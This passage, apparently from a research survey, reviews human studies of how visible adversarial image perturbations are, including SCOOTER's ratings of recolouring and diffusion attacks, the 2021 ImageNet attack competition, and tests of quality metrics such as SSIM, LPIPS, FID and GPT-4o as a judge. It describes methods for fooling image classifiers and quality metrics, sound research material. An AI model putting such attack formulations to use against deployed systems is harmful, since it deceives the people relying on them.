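Suppose σ_all is 0.2, noise in the sky has a standard deviation of 0.01, and the leaves below vary by 0.1. In the sky, the method divides by 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.048, so the noise comes out at 0.21. The same formula gives 0.83 for the leaves. This raises the noise from a tenth of the leaves' contrast to a quarter. The method reduces the natural advantage of texture by amplifying the flat areas, where a clean photograph should be smooth.

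Magnifying the example images reveals the patterns of several popular attacks. The researchers' own attack, which makes the perturbation smooth wherever the photograph is smooth, stays hidden even when magnified. They judged this by eye on a few images and did not test it with independent viewers. Clean photographs can also contain grain or compression marks, so a proper test would need to count how often people mistake these marks for an attack.

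### Changes that sway people's choices

A perturbation can also affect what people think a picture shows. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs by 32 brightness levels, enough for people to notice. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, and blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

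People made more mistakes on these pictures than on clean ones. To check whether the noise simply made the pictures harder to see, the researchers added the same noise upside down. The flipped noise was just as strong but changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made fewer mistakes with the flipped noise than with the original, although the difference was borderline for pictures of spiders and snakes.

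In another test, neither answer was correct. A participant might see an aeroplane altered toward "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of classes, people chose the class the image was altered toward more than half the time. When viewers had no time limit, the perturbations generally didn't change what they saw.

Forced choices need careful controls, however. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict the label a network would give to an adversarial image, even when the image looked like television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement with the network was weak, varied a lot between people and images, and dropped to near chance once they controlled for factors such as the labels offered. They suggest that people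 were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels, and gave people unlimited time. In the most informative experiment, 389 participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, one version of an omelette photograph was altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Participants had to pick the more cat-like picture in some blocks and the more truck-like one in others. A preference for the less distorted picture can't explain the results, because the answers changed with the question while the pictures stayed the same.

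Even at a budget of 2 levels, people chose the picture that the networks favoured 52% of the time. The figure was 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the perturbations. The effect on people grew with the budget, but they made relatively few errors when classifying single images, even at 16 levels.

Whether people notice a perturbation depends mainly on its strength and on how well the picture hides it. Its influence on them also depends on whether it resembles features of another class, which is why flipping the noise weakened the effect without making the noise fainter. In a control experiment, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people judged the targeted pictures more distorted than pictures with mirrored noise, but this difference did not explain which pictures they found more cat-like.

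The questions also require different amounts of evidence. A viewer has to be fairly sure that something is wrong before reporting that an image looks altered, but even a faint impression can change the answer to a forced choice. A rate of 52% is about two choices per hundred more than guessing would give, so participants could hardly tell from their own answers that anything had influenced them.

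## Studies of whether people notice recoloured and regenerated images

Most recolouring and diffusion attacks have no pixel limit, so people have to judge whether the results look like ordinary photographs.

Fazlija and colleagues therefore made human ratings part of their definition. In SCOOTER, an attack produces imperceptible adversarial examples if its images meet three conditions:

1. The correct label is the same as before the change.
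2. The model gives a wrong answer.
3. People's average rating of how real the altered images look is within a set tolerance of their average rating for images from the original dataset.

The third condition applies to an attack's images as a group, so an attack can meet it even if a few of its images get very low ratings. SCOOTER's scale runs from −2 to +2. Suppose real photographs average 0.9, one altered image in twenty gets the lowest rating, and the rest look as real as the photographs. The altered images then average 0.755, which is 0.145 below the photographs and within SCOOTER's tolerance of 0.2.

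### Six attacks and 346 viewers

Fazlija and colleagues tested three recolouring attacks and three diffusion attacks on ImageNet photographs. The six attacks left different traces:

- SemanticAdv is Hosseini and Poovendran's hue-and-saturation attack, here with up to 1,000 tries per image. Its images tended to have a subtle greyish tint.
- cAdv recolours parts of a picture with a colourisation network, and mostly left distinct patches of colour.
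- NCF (Natural Color Fool) gives each region colours that are common for that kind of object in another photo collection. It often put strong colour over the whole picture, such as an unrealistic red in a photograph of a green lizard.
- DiffAttack changes the latent code inside a diffusion model while trying to preserve the picture's structure. It altered edges in the background, made some textures unnaturally smooth and garbled written text.
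- AdvPP fits a diffusion model to the original photograph and then steers it toward a wrong answer. It slightly sharpened edges and deformed the background.
- ACA searches a diffusion model's latent space more freely. It produced what were really new pictures, with an abstract version of the main object and little background detail.

The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 defended at 4/255. The researchers chose 2,966 photographs that this network classified correctly with high confidence, each showing a single ImageNet object. They left out or cropped pictures with watermarks, filters or other visible edits, which people might have mistaken for an attack.

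The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Participants had to pass a colour-vision test, pick the altered image in at least five of six pairs, and fail no more than one of six attention checks. The researchers made the altered images for these pairs by hand in a photo editor so that the screening would not favour any one attack. Of the 128 people who accepted the invitation to the first experiment, 74 remained after 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the pairs test, 5 failed the attention checks, and 16 left or had technical problems.

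Across the six experiments, 346 people completed the study. Each rated 50 real photographs and 50 images from a single attack, one at a time, on a scale from "definitely modified" (−2) to "definitely real" (+2).

### Why finding no difference is not enough

If a study finds no significant difference in how real two sets of images look, the sets may look equally real, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose five people rate a few images and the estimated gap is 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 1.3. The difference is not significant, but a gap of more than a full point is still plausible.

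Equivalence testing assumes that the gap is larger than a stated margin unless the data show otherwise. SCOOTER sets the margin at ±0.2 and uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out that real images score more than 0.2 higher than altered ones and the other to rule out the reverse. At the usual 5% level, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must therefore lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. An interval from 0.05 to 0.15 would pass, even though the difference would be significant in an ordinary test.

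The margin comes from simulations. For each recolouring attack, the researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and calculated each group's average rating of the real photographs. In the experiment with the most variation, the averages ran from 0.748 to 1.114, always within 0.2 of the overall average of 0.921. The margin therefore reflects how much the average depends on who takes part, not how large a difference matters to people, and another researcher could reasonably choose a different one.

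### How large the gaps were

| Attack | Success rate | Real images | Altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.106 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.870 |
| SemanticAdv | 14.2% | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.984 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.386 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.593 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.716 |

No attack came close to passing the equivalence test. AdvPP's gap is 0.587 − (−0.519) = 1.106, more than five times the margin of 0.2, and NCF's is 1.029 − (−1.687) = 2.716, nearly fourteen times. All six attacks would have failed even with a margin of ±1. Failing an equivalence test doesn't by itself prove that a difference exists, but the p-values for the upper limit were all 1.000, so a test in the opposite direction would give very strong evidence that the gaps exceed 0.2.

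In Fazlija and colleagues' figures, the more successful attacks tended to be more visible, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between success rate and gap. This suggests a trade-off, although the paper concludes that an attack's success rate does not correlate with its imperceptibility. Six attacks are too few to be sure, and there are exceptions. For example, ACA succeeded three times as often as SemanticAdv, with a slightly smaller gap.

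The real photographs also got lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, even though they came from the same set. People took longer in these two experiments, at a little over 8 seconds per image compared with 6 to 7 in the other four. The researchers suggest that these attacks made viewers unsure about every picture. If so, part of AdvPP's smaller gap comes from doubts about the real photographs.

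The comparison between attacks has another weakness. People rated only the images that had fooled the model, so they judged each attack on a different set of photographs. NCF succeeded on about 2,700 of the 2,966 photographs but AdvPP on only 241, and those 241 may have been the ones that needed the least change.

### Whether the defended target forced larger edits

These attacks might have looked better against an undefended model, but Fazlija and colleagues chose a defended one to force changes beyond faint noise. They acknowledge that the effects of cAdv and NCF look milder in the papers that introduced them, and suggest that either the defended model required stronger edits or those papers showed their better examples. The photographs probably also made the attacks harder, since the model was especially confident about them.

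There is also a theoretical reason to expect lower quality, at least for targeted attacks. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) explains that few images both look like the original and resemble the target class enough for a strongly defended classifier to assign them to it, and that those a generator finds tend to be of poor quality.

Fazlija and colleagues ran the altered images through four ordinary classifiers to check whether their result was specific to the defended model. They counted how many classifiers each image fooled and compared that count with the image's human rating. The rank correlations were close to zero, from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv, and they concluded that visibility did not depend on the target model.

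This check doesn't really answer the objection. All the images came from attacks on the defended model, so they already contained any extra distortion that model had forced. SemanticAdv also gave little variation to correlate, because 92% of its images fooled none of the four. A better test would run the same attacks directly against ordinary models and ask people to rate the resulting images.

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, come closer to this. They made images with four attacks, including DiffAttack, on undefended models and showed them one at a time to eight people, who answered "original" or "modified". The viewers called 91.5% of clean images original, and 57.0% of DiffAttack's. In SCOOTER, DiffAttack's average rating was between "probably modified" and "definitely modified", so its images seem to have looked less modified when the target was undefended.

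But people could still tell DiffAttack's images apart from clean ones. Its 57.0% should be compared with the 91.5% for clean images, not with the 50% that Shaar and colleagues give as the chance level, which makes the attack look successful. The sensitivity formula from the noise studies gives a d′ of about 1.2 for DiffAttack and 2.2 to 2.6 for the other three attacks. The comparison with SCOOTER is also rough. Shaar and colleagues' study was very small, as they say, and DiffAttack's images appeared among much noisier ones, which may have made them look clean.

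One of the other three was the researchers' own method, which shifts the latent code of an autoencoder taken from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The method penalises changes of more than 16 brightness levels per value, but viewers called only 19.0% of its images original. Passing a photograph through the autoencoder without any attack gave a PSNR of 26.0 dB, a typical change of about 13 levels, and the attack lowered the PSNR to 22.3 dB, or about 20 levels. Viewers did not rate the plain reconstructions, so it isn't clear how much of what they noticed was due to the attack.

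### Viewers who were looking for changes

SCOOTER's participants knew what to look for. The study's advertised title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", the instructions showed examples of filters, noise and odd colours, and a leaderboard rewarded correct ratings. Half of the images were altered, far more than people would expect in ordinary life. Each person also saw 50 images from the same attack, so they could learn its typical look.

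Someone scrolling past these pictures would surely notice less, and SCOOTER can't measure how much less. But the same people also rated real photographs under the same conditions, so general suspicion should lower both averages and can't easily explain a gap of one to three points between them. The instructions also warned that real ImageNet photographs could be old, unclear or yellowish from indoor lighting, which should have reduced false alarms about colour.

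Screening out people who are bad at spotting edits could also widen the gap. In one experiment, the researchers let in seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right. Adding their answers barely changed the average for cAdv's images, from −1.674 to −1.650, but seven people are too few to show much about the wider public.

Image size may also have been a clue. The researchers ran DiffAttack at 224 by 224 pixels and AdvPP at 256 by 256, while most real photographs kept their original dimensions. If participants saw the altered images as squares, or enlarged from those sizes, they could have recognised some of them without noticing the attack itself.

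### The 2021 competition on ImageNet

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier contest on an Alibaba platform in which human judges compared unrestricted attacks. About a hundred teams entered. The organisers selected finalists using automated scores and expert recommendations, then ran the finalists' attacks on 5,000 unseen photographs.

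Five people judged each successful image next to its original. They voted on whether its meaning had changed, and an image lost all its points if the majority said yes. They also rated its quality on a five-point scale. The final score was

Σ S(x′) · Q(x′) / 5

Here S is 1 if the meaning stayed the same and 0 otherwise, and Q is the average quality rating. The sum covers only images that fooled the model, so the highest possible score was 5,000. (The published rules number the best quality level 1 and the worst 5, which would reward bad images. The judges must have scored them the other way round, because the winning team gives 5 as the best possible average.)

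The winning team, AdvRandom, scored 2,210. Although the rules allowed any kind of change, its attack was ordinary noise with an L∞ budget. For each photograph, the team tried budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 levels in turn, and stopped when a separate group of models gave the correct class a probability below 1%. At least two more of the top five teams also used L∞ limits. Their results allow a rough comparison:

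| Team | Budget in brightness levels | Success rate | Average quality | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 4 to 64, set per image | 78% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| Advers | 32 | 95% | 1.90 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 16 | 78% | 2.30 | 1,805 |

The quality averages count images with a changed meaning as zero. Advers fooled the model most often of the three, but its images lost so much quality that it came fourth. AdvRandom and fangzheng00 had almost the same success rate, so AdvRandom's lead came from better-looking images. A likely reason is that it set the budget separately for each photograph. Its average quality score was still slightly below the middle of the scale.

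The automated scores in the first two rounds favoured images close to their originals, so attacks that made larger changes may have been eliminated before any person saw the images. Advers tried several kinds of attack early on and chose L∞ noise because it scored higher. The results therefore don't show that noise looks better than recolouring.

The judges also saw each original, unlike SCOOTER's participants, which would count against a recolouring that looks natural by itself.

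Fazlija and colleagues later tested an attack from the winning team, with the pixel limit removed. The attack was built on other models, and only 108 of its 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the defended ResNet-50. Fifty new participants gave those images an average rating of −0.518, compared with 0.487 for real photographs. The gap of 1.005 is the smallest in any SCOOTER experiment, but still about five times the margin.

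### Other questions in recent studies

Some newer studies test only part of what SCOOTER measures. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* extends AdvPP from a single photograph to a set of photographs of the same thing, such as one particular corgi. It then generates a new picture of that corgi, perhaps in another pose or place, that fools the classifier. Five annotators judged whether the pictures showed the same item, which tests label validity but not naturalness.

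*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) presents an attack that changes the lighting in photographs of faces to stop face-swapping software from working properly. Seventy-two people saw 100 images for two seconds each, 25 of them original and 75 altered by one of three attacks, and rated the artefacts from 1 to 5. They noticed fewer problems with the lighting attack than with the other two. But these ratings don't measure how much the lighting differs from the original photograph's.

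## Tests of image-quality metrics against human judgement

Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study like SCOOTER costs about £215 per attack. Many researchers therefore use a computed score instead. Full-reference metrics compare the altered image with its original, no-reference metrics need only the altered image, and a third type compares two sets of images.

Researchers usually test a metric by calculating its rank correlation with people's answers. The correlation is 1 if the metric and the people rank the images in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A good result can be near 1 or −1, depending on what the metric and the answers measure. For example, PSNR is higher for images closer to the original, so a good result against detection rates is near −1.

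### How the metrics work

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images through a small window that slides over both. In each window, it uses the average brightness μ, the contrast σ, and the covariance σ₁₂, which is high if light and dark areas fall in the same places:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂) × (σ₁₂ + C₃)/(σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The three constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. Identical images score 1.

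If an attacker adds random noise with a standard deviation of 8 brightness levels to a photograph of leaves under a clear sky, PSNR is 30.1 dB in both the leaves and the sky. If the sky's original contrast is 0.01 and the leaves' is 0.1, SSIM with the usual constants is about 0.53 in the sky and 0.96 in the leaves. SSIM therefore captures some of the masking that PSNR misses. But many versions of SSIM convert the images to grey first, which hides some colour changes. SSIM also compares windows at the same position in both images, so a one-pixel shift that nobody would notice lowers the score.

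LPIPS compares two images by passing them through a classification network and adding up the differences between the network's internal responses. Its developers weighted these differences to match people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. Adversarial perturbations are designed to change a network's responses, so the LPIPS distance can be large even when people see almost no difference.

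DISTS also uses a network's responses, but it applies a formula similar to SSIM's to statistics of those responses over the whole picture. Swapping one patch of grass for another hardly affects these statistics, so DISTS rates the altered picture as close to the original, although a viewer comparing the two could see that the blades had moved.

CIEDE2000 measures the difference between two colours. It compares their lightness, vividness and hue, and weights the differences to match human vision, for example by giving less weight to differences between vivid colours than between greys. Researchers usually calculate it for each pixel and take the average or sum. The weighting makes it better than L2 at measuring recolouring, but it doesn't account for masking or for whether the new colour suits the object.

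TOPIQ is a network trained on human quality ratings. It uses its responses to objects and scenes to weight differences in fine detail by importance. Like any trained metric, it may do badly on kinds of damage missing from its training data.

NIQE scores an image without comparing it to an original. It measures how far the statistics of how neighbouring pixels vary in the image depart from those of good photographs. A photograph can therefore score well even if an attack has replaced its subject, and a clean cartoon may score badly because its pixels vary differently from those in photographs.

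The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares sets of images. The Inception network turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of these lists for real images (R) and generated or altered ones (G):

FID = ‖μ_R − μ_G‖² + Tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. FID does not depend on which altered image came from which original. If an attack shuffled the photographs so that each was replaced by a different one from the same set, FID would be zero.

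None of the human studies discussed below tested DISTS, CIEDE2000 or NIQE on adversarial images, so there is less evidence about these three metrics than one might expect given their popularity.

### Equal distances that look different

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), argued that a small pixel distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary because a slightly shifted photograph looks like the original even though the pixel distance between them can be large. To show that it isn't sufficient, they altered MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs within the L0, L2 and L∞ limits used in earlier papers, and people often put the altered image in a different class from the original.

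Sen and colleagues point out that this test depends on people misreading tiny pictures, whereas people notice a change in a normal-sized photograph long before they would name a different object. Their own experiment measured when a change becomes just noticeable. The 42 participants whose data they kept started from a clean photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they could see it. The ten kinds of change included two adversarial attacks, scattered dots and solid rectangles. If a metric matched human vision, it would give all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph the same distance from the original.

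The L2 distance at which people noticed a change depended on the kind of change. On the macaw, the median was 1,049 for PGD noise and 4,402 for a loss of contrast, which made dark values lighter and light values darker across the whole picture. Spread over all the colour values, these distances are about 2 and 8.5 brightness levels. People could therefore miss a smooth loss of contrast with four times the L2 distance of the noise they noticed. L∞ failed because it does not measure the area of a change. On the cat, a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels became noticeable at 35 levels and one of 101 by 101 pixels at 12.

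One comparison counts against every norm of this family at once. If an attacker changes s values by the same amount a, the p-norm of the change is

a · s^(1/p)

If a p-norm predicted what people notice, two changes that alter the same number of values should become noticeable at the same amount of change per value, whatever p is. Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in a cat photograph, either at random positions or around the eyes. The median threshold for noticing the change was 62 levels for the random dots but only 37 around the eyes.

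SSIM and the distance between the Inception network's internal responses also failed this kind of test. For just-noticeable versions of the macaw, the median network distance was 13.6 with PGD noise and 1.8 with random red dots. People found the two equally hard to see, but PGD had been designed to change the network's responses.

The 3-norm had the least variable distances of all the measures tested, but this is weak evidence for using it. To make the measures comparable, the researchers divided each distance by the original image's distance from a black image, then compared the standard deviations of the results. This method favors measures that produce small numbers. For example, if two just-noticeable changes score 0.02 and 0.08, they differ by 0.06. Squaring the measure reduces that difference to 0.006 without changing the order of any images.

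The thresholds are probably also lower than in ordinary viewing, because participants could flip between versions in the same place on the screen, which makes small changes easier to spot.

### High correlations for simple measures

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) released the first public set of human ratings for adversarial images in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 images. Eighteen people saw each image beside its original and rated the damage on a five-point scale from "very annoying" to "imperceptible". The table gives the metrics' absolute rank correlations with these ratings and with those Liu, Zhou and colleagues later collected on a finer scale.

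| Measure | Fezza and colleagues | Liu, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.182 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| L∞ | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.827 |
| MAD | 0.973 | 0.868 |

MAD, or "most apparent distortion", uses one method for faint damage and another for obvious damage, and blends the two.

Fezza and colleagues concluded that the norms are unsuitable and that full-reference metrics should replace them. Their results support this for L∞ but not for L2, since only MAD ranked the images better than L2 did. L2 and PSNR have identical rank correlations in both studies because all the images within each study were the same size. PSNR had a higher linear correlation than L2 in the 2019 study (0.962 against 0.914), probably because its logarithmic scale matches the rating scale better.

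The poor result for L∞ matters more because many attack papers use L∞ as their limit. L0's performance depended heavily on the choice of attacks. All six attacks in the 2019 study spread noise widely, and L0 did well. The later study added attacks that change a few pixels or blocks by a large amount, and L0 became almost useless.

The wide range of attack strengths also raised the correlations in 2019. The strongest FGSM setting was 200 times the weakest, so the images ranged from apparently untouched to badly damaged, and almost any measure of change could rank them roughly correctly.

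### Comparing attacks and comparing images

*Hide and Seek* and SCOOTER seem to disagree about whether metrics work. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues compared 24 metrics with the share of altered images that people detected, across 23 attack settings. They also calculated the correlations for noise attacks alone in two of the three viewing conditions:

| | Side by side | With samples | No reference |
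|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR, all attacks | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 |
| LPIPS, all attacks | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| PSNR, noise attacks | not given | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| LPIPS, noise attacks | not given | 0.81 | 0.75 |

In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 full-reference metrics with the average human rating of each image, separately for each attack. TOPIQ did best overall, but its correlation with the ratings was 0.459 for SemanticAdv, 0.267 for DiffAttack, and between −0.06 and 0.14 for the other four attacks. PSNR was the best metric for NCF, with a correlation of only 0.149.

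The studies differ mainly in whether they ranked attacks or individual images. For example, three noise attacks might have average PSNRs of 25, 35 and 45 dB, and people might detect them 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. PSNR would then rank the attacks perfectly. But if every image from the middle attack had a PSNR between 34 and 36 dB, PSNR could barely predict which of those images people would notice. That would depend more on whether the noise fell on sky or leaves, and averaging over an attack hides such differences between images.

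This also explains why the two rating studies found high correlations even though they scored individual images. Their images came from many attacks and strengths, so a metric could do well mostly by separating strong changes from weak ones. A correlation of 0.9 on such a mixture doesn't show that the metric can identify which of two images from the same attack has the less visible changes.

The type of change also affects how well metrics match human judgement. Full-reference metrics measure distance from the original, which SCOOTER's viewers never saw. That can't be the whole problem, because both metrics in the table stayed at 0.75 for noise attacks even when viewers had no original. They did worse when filters, warping and patches were included. The Instagram filter, for example, had the lowest PSNR of any setting (12.6 dB) but was hard to spot without the original. All six SCOOTER attacks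 recolour or regenerate the image, so PSNR and similar metrics were likely to match viewers' judgements poorly.

Some of SCOOTER's low correlations also reflect how few people rated each image. The number of participants and rated images gives an average of about 1.7 ratings per image for NCF, 2 for DiffAttack and ACA, 9 for SemanticAdv and 10 for AdvPP. If r is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same images, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

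R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

and no metric can be expected to correlate with that average by more than √R. If r were 0.2, the ceiling would be about 0.55 for NCF and 0.85 for AdvPP. So a correlation of 0.13 for NCF is less damning than it looks, especially as nearly all of its images got very low ratings and there was little variation to predict. AdvPP is a clearer failure. Its images had about ten ratings each and an average nearer the middle of the scale, but TOPIQ's correlation was still only 0.097.

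### Scores that favoured the most visible attack

For whole sets of images, Fazlija and colleagues used a version of FID that takes its features from DINOv2 instead of Inception. The table lists the results next to the gaps in human ratings. A smaller gap is better, and a smaller Fréchet distance and a higher TOPIQ score are supposed to be better too.

| Attack | Altered images (approx.) | Fréchet distance | Average TOPIQ | Rating gap |
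|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 240 | 1,865 | 0.359 | 1.106 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.278 | 1.870 |
| SemanticAdv | 420 | 1,329 | 0.458 | 1.984 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | 696 | 0.391 | 2.386 |
| cAdv | 910 | 548 | 0.299 | 2.593 |
| NCF | 2,730 | 147 | 0.346 | 2.716 |

The Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in nearly the opposite order from people, with a rank correlation of −0.94. It ranks NCF best and AdvPP worst. NCF also came first when the researchers combined eight automated scores into one ranking.

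The number of images probably explains much of this. The three attacks with the most extreme distances have the most images (NCF) and the fewest (AdvPP and SemanticAdv), and over all six attacks the rank correlation between distance and number of images is −0.83. Two effects could produce this pattern. First, DINOv2 describes each image with hundreds of features or more, and 240 images are too few to estimate how those features vary together. Second, the sets differ in content, because NCF's images cover nearly all the original photographs while AdvPP's cover only a small part of them. Calculating the distance for 240 randomly chosen clean photographs would be a simple check. If that distance is also large, the score for AdvPP is a poor measure of the attack's changes.

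TOPIQ avoids this problem because it scores each image separately. Fazlija and colleagues found that its ranking of the attacks was closer to the human one. That is true, but the agreement is still weak. TOPIQ's rank correlation with the rating gap is about 0.1 in the right direction, or 0.4 with the ratings of the altered images alone. It gave ACA the lowest score, although people ranked ACA second or third.

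### A metric trained on adversarial images

Metrics might do better if they learned from ratings of adversarial images. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained such a model, called A2SM, on part of their own collection. Two networks extract features from the original and the altered image, one for fine detail and the other for the picture as a whole. The model then estimates a score sᵢ for each patch i and gives the patch a weight wᵢ, which depends on the strength of the change and the importance of that part of the original. The final score is the weighted average:

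score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

On photographs not used in training, the model's scores had a linear correlation of 0.984 with human ratings and a rank correlation of 0.978, compared with 0.885 for PSNR.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the training data. AHIQ, an older learned metric, had a rank correlation of 0.457 using its original weights and 0.972 after retraining on the same collection. A2SM's design therefore added less than 0.01 to the correlation.

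The test is also easier than it may appear. The researchers split the collection by photograph, so the test photographs were new, but the attacks, their settings and the target network were the same as in training. A model could score well by learning how people usually rate the typical pattern of each attack at each strength. A harder test would leave one attack out of training completely.

The closest available evidence comes from tests on other collections of damaged images. After training on adversarial images, A2SM had a rank correlation of 0.892 on LIVE, which contains familiar damage such as blur and compression, but only 0.531 on PIPAL, which includes the output of image-restoration software. A version trained on the conventional TID2013 collection reached 0.875 on adversarial images, slightly below PSNR. The model can learn to rate the kinds of damage it was trained on, but it doesn't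 seem to have learned a general rule for what people notice. Recoloured and regenerated images would be even less like the adversarial images it was trained on, since all 12 attacks in that collection were of the restricted kind.

### GPT-4o as a judge

Fazlija and colleagues also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to rate SCOOTER's images. They gave it written instructions based on those for human participants and one image per request, and it returned a number from −2 to +2. Rating 2,966 images this way would cost about $4.90, compared with $293 for a human study.

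| Images | Correctly judged by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average rating | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 95.8% | 1.81 | 0.59 to 1.03 |
| NCF | 94.7% | −1.50 | −1.69 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | −1.41 | −1.67 |
| SemanticAdv | 89.1% | −0.91 | −1.06 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | −1.51 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 61.4% | −0.63 | −1.16 |
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 0.50 | −0.52 |

A judgement counts as correct if the rating is above zero for a real image or below zero for an altered one. GPT-4o's average ratings rank the six attacks in much the same order as people's rating gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.83. This is a far closer match than the Fréchet distance or TOPIQ achieves, although six attacks are too few for a precise comparison.

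The figure for AdvPP is low partly because GPT-4o gave most images a high rating unless it detected something clearly wrong. It still failed to give a positive rating much more often for AdvPP images (29.5%) than for real photographs (4.2%). The difference corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2, using the same sensitivity measure as the noise studies. A lower threshold for calling an image altered would catch more AdvPP images but also produce more false alarms.

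GPT-4o is therefore useful for cheaply ruling out attacks that make visible changes. If it flags nearly all of an attack's images, people will probably notice the changes too. But a good rating from GPT-4o doesn't show that an attack is imperceptible, because it gave AdvPP's images a positive average rating and people gave them a negative one. These results are also weak evidence of how current models would do, since GPT-4o is more than two years old.

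### Fooling the metrics

Learned metrics are neural networks, so an attacker can use the usual methods against them. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, did this to FID in both directions. With f as Inception's list of features, they first looked for small changes to real photographs that would move the features as far as possible:

maximise ‖f(x) − f(x + δ)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

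They then started from random noise and adjusted it until its features matched those of a real photograph:

minimise ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂

| Images compared with ImageNet | FID |
|---|---|
| The same photographs, unaltered | 0 |
| Photographs changed by at most 1.3 levels | 3,013 |
| Photographs changed by at most 2.6 levels | 7,929 |
| Noise with matching features | 1.05 |

The pictures of noise were almost identical to ImageNet as measured by FID, while the nearly unchanged photographs were extremely different from it. Alfarra and colleagues made FID harder to manipulate by replacing Inception with an adversarially trained version.

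A2SM was also vulnerable. Liu, Zhou and colleagues took images already altered by FGSM and added a second perturbation of about 1.3 levels to raise A2SM's predicted score. The average score rose by 9 to 20 points, depending on the strength of the first attack, on a scale where each category of visible damage covers 20 points. An image could therefore move up a whole category while looking almost the same. The researchers recommend A2SM for checking finished images but not for guiding an attack.

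PSNR is harder to cheat because any change to the original lowers it. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, tested 15 no-reference metrics against nine attacks that try to raise a score without improving the picture. Some of the metrics resisted well. One of the attacks keeps the mean squared error fixed while the quality score rises. If g₁ is the direction that most increases the score and g₂ the direction that most increases the error, each step follows

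g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / g₂·g₂) g₂

The subtraction removes the part of the step that would change the error, and a small correction then offsets any drift. PSNR therefore stays almost constant, however high the other score rises.

Antsiferova and colleagues also cite a similar problem that involved no deliberate attack on a viewer. In a 2021 comparison of video encoders, the encoders that scored highest on VMAF, a learned quality metric, were not the ones people rated best. Some encoders have a setting that optimises the video for VMAF.

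*Guardians of Image Quality* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 defences for image-quality metrics against 14 attacks. Defending a metric is harder than defending a classifier, because the metric has to recover the right score rather than just the right label, even if the picture was damaged before the attack. Blurring an image to remove a perturbation can reduce the quality that the metric is supposed to measure.

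Adversarial training is also difficult because every attacked image needs a correct quality score. The original image's rating is too high if the attack has made the picture worse, and collecting new human ratings throughout training would be impractical. Gushchin and colleagues instead lowered the original rating by an amount based on SSIM or LPIPS, so errors in those metrics could carry over into the metric being trained.

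## Experiments that build a quality limit into generation

An attack can use a quality score during its search, not only afterwards. Evaluators can then measure how often a model fails on images that meet a stated quality requirement. The measurement is useful only if the score still reflects what people see.

### Three ways to set the limit

Suppose an attack can choose among four versions of a photograph of a dog. The last column is 1 − SSIM, so a higher number means lower quality.

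| Version | Probability of "dog" | Fools the network | Quality loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unaltered) | 0.90 | no | 0 |
| B | 0.60 | no | 0.02 |
| C | 0.20 | yes | 0.08 |
| D | 0.02 | yes | 0.20 |

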